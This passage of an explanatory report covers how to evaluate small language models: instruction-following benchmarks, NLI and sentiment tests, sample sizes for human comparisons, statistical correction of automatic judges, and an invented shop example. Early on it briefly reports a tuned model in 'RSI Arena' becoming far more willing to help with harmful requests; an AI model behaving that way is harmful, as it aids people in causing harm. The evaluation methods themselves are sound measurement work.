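| Preference | Which answer people would rather have | Blind comparisons by the intended readers |

One score can improve without the others. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), tuning on a carefully selected part of a dataset raised scores for knowledge and answer quality, but not for following checkable rules, for which tuning on the full dataset worked best. A model may also need a fifth score, for safety. In the second stage of *RSI Arena*, voters liked the MiniMax agent's model better than before, but its score for giving useful help with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5 out of 100.

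People are not always the best judges of whether an answer follows instructions. In *IF-RewardBench* (2026), human judges had an F1 of 0.92 at identifying requirements that an answer met and 0.74 for those it missed. Part of that gap arises because only a quarter of the requirements were missed, and F1 tends to be lower for the rarer class. Even so, a program is better for counting words.

The untuned model is a useful baseline because it shows what tuning added. The Alibaba team Qwen publishes an untuned version of its 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, and *MobileMoE* (2026), which describes models for phones, runs the same 14 basic tests before and after tuning. An untuned model is a fairer baseline for label scoring than for writing, because it may not have learned to end an answer, as was the case with NVIDIA's untuned model in *RSI Arena*. A better baseline for drafting is whatever the company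 uses now, such as a standard template. The evaluator should also report the majority-class rate for classification.

Anyone who wants to replace human ratings with a cheaper measure should first test it on models that differ in tuning data as well as size, since size alone can raise both the ratings and the measure. A measure that ranks models well may still be poor at judging single answers. The automatic rule checker in *LASER* (2025) had a correlation of 0.995 with IFEval's results across models, but only 0.523 for individual answers. The checker could help someone choose a model, but not decide which replies to send.

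A second check is whether the measure agrees with votes better than always choosing the longer answer does. One agent in *RSI Arena* used a reward model to select prompts and versions of its model. By the agent's own measurement, the reward model agreed with votes about as well as answer length alone did.

### When NLI and sentiment tests fit

NLI and sentiment tests are the right choice when the product does the same kind of work, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative (sentiment classification) or checking whether a help page supports a sentence in a draft reply (NLI). For these products, accuracy is close to what users care about, and a human preference test would add little.

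The test items should still come from the product's own texts, with labels that follow the company's definitions. If a shop counts every refund request as a complaint, however polite, some test items should be friendly refund requests, because a model may use the usual meaning of "complaint" instead, as the models with high IFFRs did with familiar tasks. The evaluator should parse the answers the way the finished software will, count unusable replies as errors, and report balanced accuracy if some labels are rare.

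Classification tests can also detect skills lost in further tuning. *RSI Arena* includes BBQ, a benchmark of questions that invite social stereotypes. Some of these questions give no basis for choosing between two people, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. After the second round of tuning, the MiMo agent's model fell from 84.7% to 56.5% on BBQ because it more often named a person on these questions. Its rating from voters fell by only 14 points relative to NVIDIA's version.

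The MiniMax agent's model had a similar drop, from 82.4% to 56.9%, but 1,877 of its 5,000 answers contained no readable choice. An evaluator should therefore count unreadable answers before concluding that a model has lost a skill.

To detect a smaller loss, the evaluator should give both versions the same items and count the answers that changed. If $b$ items went from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, then

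$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance. Suppose accuracy on 400 items falls from 80% to 76%, with 30 items newly wrong and 14 newly right. Then $z$ is 16/√44, or about 2.4, which is good evidence of a loss. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of items would give only about 1.4.

### Rules that a program can check

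Requests with rules that a program can verify fall between tasks with a fixed label and tasks with a free-form answer. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes IFEval, a set of 541 prompts that each contain at least one rule. There are 25 kinds of rule, such as a word limit, a required keyword, a number of bullet points or a ban on commas. The researchers used a language model to help remove contradictory prompts and vary the wording, then checked every prompt by hand.

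To check a limit of 100 words, the program counts the words in the reply. This check gives the strict score, which can be unfair where exact wording matters. If an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting marks can make a simple text match fail.

The loose score allows for this. The program makes eight versions of the reply by removing the asterisks used for formatting, the first line, the last line, any combination of these, or nothing. The reply passes if any version passes:

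$$\text{loose}(r) = \max_{t = 1, \dots, 8} \text{check}(T_t(r))$$

Here $r$ is the reply, $T_t$ makes version $t$, and the check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Suppose a 106-word reply starts with the line "Sure, here it is:" and ends with the line "Hope it helps." Removing both lines leaves 99 words, so the reply passes the loose check although the user received more than 100 words. Zhou and colleagues warn about such false passes and use the loose score to supplement the strict one.

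IFEval also has two ways of adding up results. The prompt-level score counts a prompt only if the reply follows all its rules, while the instruction-level score counts each rule separately. In November 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.9% by the strict prompt-level measure and 85.4% by the loose instruction-level one. IFEval scores are hard to compare unless the developers say which measure they used.

IFEval does not test whether an answer is true or good. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words, which a short reply naming the wrong person would meet. Some of its rules, such as writing entirely in capital letters, are also unusual in everyday requests. *IFBench* is a newer, harder test of the same type, with 58 types of rule according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026).

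### Splitting a request into yes-or-no questions

Many requirements are clear to a reader but hard to check with a program. *INFOBENCH* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) divides each request into yes-or-no questions. One request is for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each starting with the customer's number, followed by a two-sentence summary. It becomes eight questions, including whether there are exactly ten reviews, whether every review is one sentence long and whether the summary captures the main points.

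The score is the share of requirements that the model meets over the whole benchmark:

$$\text{DRFR} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} r_{i,j}}{\sum_i m_i}$$

where $m_i$ is the number of requirements in request $i$, and $r_{i,j}$ is 1 if the answer meets requirement $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. If a model meets five of the eight hotel requirements and all three of a simpler request, its score is 8/11, or 73%. Averaging the two requests would give 81%, so the formula gives more weight to requests with many parts.

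INFOBENCH splits 500 requests into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. The easier half has 252 requests in 71 domains, the same numbers as the Self-Instruct set from which Wu and colleagues drew their human test. Qin and colleagues had three experts assess five models' answers to 50 requests, first with an overall grade from 1 to 5 and then with the questions. The experts' agreement on which of two models had done better, measured by kappa, was 0.28 with overall grades and 0.53 with the questions, so splitting up a request makes human ratings considerably more consistent.

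They also compared cheaper ways of answering the questions, treating the experts' majority answer as correct.

| Who answered the questions | Cost for 50 requests | Matches the experts (%) | Reverses the experts' order of two answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts | $1,416 | – | – |
| Crowd workers | $187.50 | 84 | 13.7 |
| GPT-4 | $19.40 | 89 | 3.0 |

The 89% match rate is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Models met between 78% and 89% of the requirements in the main evaluation, so a judge that always answered "yes" could also have a high match rate. The low rate of reversed orders is better evidence that GPT-4 was useful here.

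The method counts every requirement equally, so a missing greeting lowers the score as much as a missing answer to the customer's question. A company can deal with this by marking a few requirements as essential and rejecting any answer that misses one. The method also leaves out truthfulness, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge, and some questions are still subjective, such as whether a questionnaire would be helpful to hotel guests.

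### Current scores and human ratings

The table gives recent scores on the two program-checked tests. The Qwen figures with reasoning on, and the Qwen IFEval figure with reasoning off, come from AxionML's *Qwen3.5-2B-NVFP4*. The remaining Qwen figure and the Gemma figure are Artificial Analysis results listed in Design for Online's *Qwen3.5 2B (Non-reasoning)* and *Gemma 4 E2B (Non-reasoning)*. The Nemotron figures are for the 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model in *RSI Arena*. Gemma 4 E2B has about 2 billion "effective" parameters.

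| Model | Reasoning before the answer | IFEval (%) | IFBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | off | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | on | 78.6 | 41.3 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | off | – | 33.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, untuned | – | – | 15.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, tuned by NVIDIA | off | – | 33.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, tuned by NVIDIA | on | – | 74.7 |

Reasoning changes the scores far more than the choice between the two small models. With about 300 prompts, the 4.5-point gap between Gemma and Qwen could easily be due to chance. A company that can't accept the delay of written reasoning should ignore scores from tests that used it. It should also test the exact copy of the model it will run. AxionML's compressed version of Qwen3.5-2B, which takes less memory, scored slightly lower than the original on every listed test. Its score on IFEval without reasoning was 59.5%.

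The rank correlation between IFBench scores and human votes across ten models, calculated from the tables in *RSI Arena*, was 0.57 in the first stage and 0.54 in the second. With only ten models, either of these correlations could be due to chance. The correlation for WildBench was higher, at 0.95 in the first stage and 0.79 in the second.

Much of the weak second result comes from the MiniMax agent's model, which had the lowest IFBench score, 16.3%, but ranked third with voters. The correlation across the other nine models is about 0.85. Leaving out a model after seeing its result proves little, but this model's results do show that a model can break many precise rules and still write answers people like. It would be a poor choice for a product that needs exact formats, despite its votes.

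### What developers publish

Developers of recent small models mostly report scores on knowledge, reasoning, maths and code tests. The table covers *MobileMoE*, *IronLLM* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* and the Qwen scores that AxionML lists.

| Source | Models | Tests include |
|---|---|---|
| *MobileMoE* | Models for phones | HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande, MMLU, ARC, BoolQ, DROP |
| *IronLLM* | 0.6 billion parameters | General knowledge, reasoning, Chinese, maths, code |
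| Google DeepMind | Gemma 4 E2B, E4B and larger | Multilingual knowledge, competition maths, coding, science, tool use |
| AxionML | Qwen3.5-2B | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval, IFBench, long documents, competition maths |

None of the tests named here is for NLI or sentiment. The lists are incomplete, but at least 12 of *MobileMoE*'s 14 basic tests cover something else. The closest test is BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about passages and so still needs a majority-class baseline. Researchers who train very small models still use the older tests, as Capone and colleagues did with GLUE and SuperGLUE in 2025.

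Sentiment tests may have fallen out of use because they no longer separate models well. Farajidizaji and Raina's smallest and largest models, for example, scored almost equally on one. Newer tests can be too difficult for small models. *IronLLM* reports that most benchmarks were too hard for a model of 0.6 billion parameters, so its developers added fill-in-the-blank versions and adjusted some prompts. These changes make progress during training easier to follow, but scores from adjusted prompts may not be comparable with other developers' figures.

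Human ratings are scarcest for the smallest models. Google's page lists Arena ratings for the Gemma 4 models with 31 and 26 billion parameters (1452 and 1441), but apparently none for the smaller E4B and E2B. The Hugging Face model card gives MMLU-Pro scores for E4B and E2B (69.4% and 60.0%), but these don't measure how much people would like the models' answers.

Published benchmarks can also rank the same two models in opposite orders. According to the Artificial Analysis results that Design for Online lists, Gemma 4 E2B is slightly ahead of Qwen3.5-2B on IFBench. On τ²-Bench, where a model uses software tools during a customer-service conversation, Qwen scores 81.6% and Gemma 22.2%. The τ²-Bench gap matters to a company whose model has to change bookings, but it is weak evidence of which model writes a better apology.

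Developers need published scores to draw up a shortlist. *Less Is More* (2026) describes a mobile game whose code listed seven small models at various times. The developers ran only three, because each download took 10 to 30 minutes and they might have discarded the model within hours. But scores can hide running costs. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) gives the 9-billion-parameter version 32 points on its general index and the 2-billion-parameter version 16, but the larger one generated more than 200 million tokens during the tests.

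### How many human comparisons

A win rate from a small test is imprecise. If a model wins a share $p$ of $n$ independent comparisons, the 95% interval is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 114 prompts, as in the LaMini human test, and a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points either way. A result of 55% would be consistent with a true win rate anywhere from 46% to 64%.

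To plan a test, the evaluator decides how small a difference is worth detecting. If the true win rate is $0.5 + \delta$, Lee gives the number of comparisons needed as

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{4\delta^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, usually 5%, and $1 - \beta$ is the power, the chance of detecting a real difference. For a 5% risk and 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. With a true win rate of 55%, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $n$ is 7.85/0.01, or about 785.

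| True win rate (%) | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 4,906 | 6,568 |
| 55 | 785 | 1,051 |
| 60 | 197 | 263 |
| 65 | 88 | 117 |
| 70 | 50 | 66 |

Halving the difference between two models' win rates quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. A test with 114 comparisons has 80% power only if one model would win about 63% of the time. Closer contests are fairly common. Lee found that six of 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes each on Chatbot Arena had win rates between 40% and 60%. Not finding a difference in a small test is therefore only weak evidence that two models are equally good.

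The formula leaves out ties, so the evaluator has to collect more comparisons than it gives. In the first stage of *RSI Arena*, 288 of 1,291 accepted votes (22%) were ties or "both are bad". It also assumes that the comparisons are independent, which three people's votes on the same pair of answers are not. If $m$ people rate each pair and their votes have a correlation of $\rho$, the votes are worth

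$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Three votes on each of 262 prompts make 786, but with a correlation of 0.3 they are worth only about 491. For choosing a model, one vote on each of 786 prompts is better. A small overlap between raters is still useful for checking how often they agree.

Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons to estimate the difference between the models before planning the full test. A pilot that small can show that one model is far ahead, but it can't measure a small difference. In Lee's example, a 56% win rate in 50 comparisons implies that the full test needs about 731, but the confidence interval around that 56% is 14 points either way. It is safer to base the size of the full test on the smallest difference that would change the decision.

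### Correcting an automatic judge

People can't read thousands of answers, but they can check enough to measure a judge's mistakes. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, set out a method for pass-or-fail questions, such as whether a reply contains a factual error. Let $\theta$ be the true share of bad replies, $s$ the share of bad replies that the judge flags and $f$ the share of good replies that it flags by mistake. The judge then flags a share

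$$q = f + (s - f)\,\theta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose people check 200 replies and find 30 bad ones. The judge flags 24 of those 30 and 17 of the 170 good ones, so $s$ is 0.80 and $f$ is 0.10. It then flags 18% of 4,000 other replies. The corrected estimate of the share that are bad is (0.18 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or about 11%.

The estimates of $s$ and $f$ are themselves uncertain, especially $s$, which rests on 30 replies here. Feng and colleagues allow for this when testing whether the share of bad replies is below a limit $\alpha$. They first convert the limit to the judge's scale, $\alpha' = f + (s-f)\alpha$. At the 5% level, a model passes if $q$ is below

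$$\alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J} + \frac{\alpha^2 s(1-s)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2 f(1-f)}{n_0}}$$

where $n_J$ is the number of replies only the judge has read, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of bad and good replies in the human sample. More judge labels shrink only the first term. The other two depend on how many replies people have checked.

A mediocre judge can therefore be worse than no judge. With large samples, the method beats using the human labels alone only if

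$$(s-f)^2 > \frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)}\left[\frac{\alpha^2 s(1-s)}{\theta} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2 f(1-f)}{1-\theta}\right]$$

For the judge in the example, with a limit of 20% and a true share of 15%, the left side is 0.49 and the right side is 0.87, so the company would do better to use its 200 human labels and ignore the judge's 4,000. A judge that flagged 95% of bad replies and 3% of good ones would easily meet the condition, with 0.85 on the left and 0.27 on the right.

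Feng and colleagues tested the method on small models, including toxic-comment classifiers with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter judge. The method helped most with capable judges and weak classifiers. An alternative called prediction-powered inference usually did better, though it gives less information about the judge's errors. In its simplest form, it takes the judge's figure for the large set and adds the human figure minus the judge's figure for the small set. In the example, the judge flagged 18% of the large set. On the small set, people found 15% bad and the judge flagged 20.5%, so the estimate is 18% − 5.5%, or 12.5%.

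Neither correction helps much with matters of taste. If a judge picks the same winner as people about two thirds of the time, $s - f$ is only about a third, and dividing by it triples any error in the other figures. The human sample should also include replies from every model under comparison, because a judge may be stricter with one model's style than with another's.

### Choosing a model to draft customer replies

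Suppose an online shop wants a model with 1 to 3 billion parameters to draft replies to customers' emails. Staff will edit each draft before sending it, and the prompt will contain the relevant shop policy. Two candidates, A and B, fit on the staff's laptops. The results below are invented, but the shop would do the same calculations with real ones.

The shop first has to decide whether to tune the model on its own past replies. Many buyers of small models probably will, since a copy of Qwen's model card in AlphaNeural's *Qwen3.5 2B* lists prototyping and task-specific tuning as the model's intended uses. If the shop does tune the model, it should tune both candidates on the same replies before comparing them, and keep the test emails out of the tuning data.

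It then draws 2,400 past emails at random and removes personal details. Both models answer all of them. The manager writes down the rule for choosing:

1. Reject a model unless the test shows that fewer than 15% of its drafts contradict the shop's policy.
2. If both pass, choose the one that staff prefer.
3. If the preference is unclear, choose the faster one.

NLI and sentiment accuracy play no part in the decision, since the model won't be classifying anything.

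For the preference test, the manager decides that the smallest win rate worth acting on is 58%. The formula gives 307 comparisons for 80% power. Allowing for 22% ties, the shop uses 400 of the emails. The staff who will edit the drafts each see different emails, with the two drafts in random order and the models' names hidden.

A program checks that each draft in the same 400 pairs has at most 150 words, includes the customer's case number, and doesn't promise a refund date. The shop also lists the questions in each customer's email, and a reader marks whether the draft answers each one. Two experienced employees check 200 of each model's drafts against the policy, and an automatic judge given the policy text evaluates those 200 and the remaining 2,000.

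| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that follow all three rules (%) | 72 | 83 |
| Customers' questions answered (%) | 84 | 86 |
| Policy errors found by people, in 200 drafts | 20 | 22 |
| Real errors that the judge flagged | 19 of 20 | 21 of 22 |
| Good drafts that the judge flagged | 5 of 180 | 9 of 178 |
| Drafts that the judge flagged, of 2,000 (%) | 11.5 | 15.0 |
| Corrected error rate (%) | 9.5 | 11.0 |
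| Wins in 312 comparisons without a tie | 131 | 181 |

By the judge's raw figures, B looks clearly worse and seems to be right at the 15% limit. Much of the gap disappears after correction, because the judge wrongly flagged more of B's good drafts. The remaining difference, 9.5% against 11.0%, could easily be due to chance.

Both models pass the first rule. For B, the 15% limit corresponds to 18.6% on the judge's scale, and allowing for uncertainty lowers the pass mark to 15.7%. The judge flagged 15.0%, so B passes narrowly. B would not have passed on the human labels alone, because with 200 drafts it would have needed an error rate below about 10.8%, and people found 11.0%.

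Staff preferred B in 58% of the comparisons that had a winner (95% interval about 52.5% to 63.5%), so the second rule selects B. Before accepting that result, the manager checks whether B won because its drafts were longer. B won 80 (57%) of the 140 comparisons where the drafts differed by fewer than 15 words. Those comparisons are too few to settle the question alone, but length doesn't seem to explain the preference.

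Most of A's failures on the three rules were missing case numbers, which the shop's software could add to every draft. A's lower score on those rules would therefore have been no reason to reject it if it had won the preference test.

The shop keeps the 400 emails and B's results. When it next tunes the model, it can run the same emails again and look for new policy errors. If it has started using the model to sort incoming mail, it should also add a labelled set of emails to the test and count those that the old version sorted correctly but the new one gets wrong.
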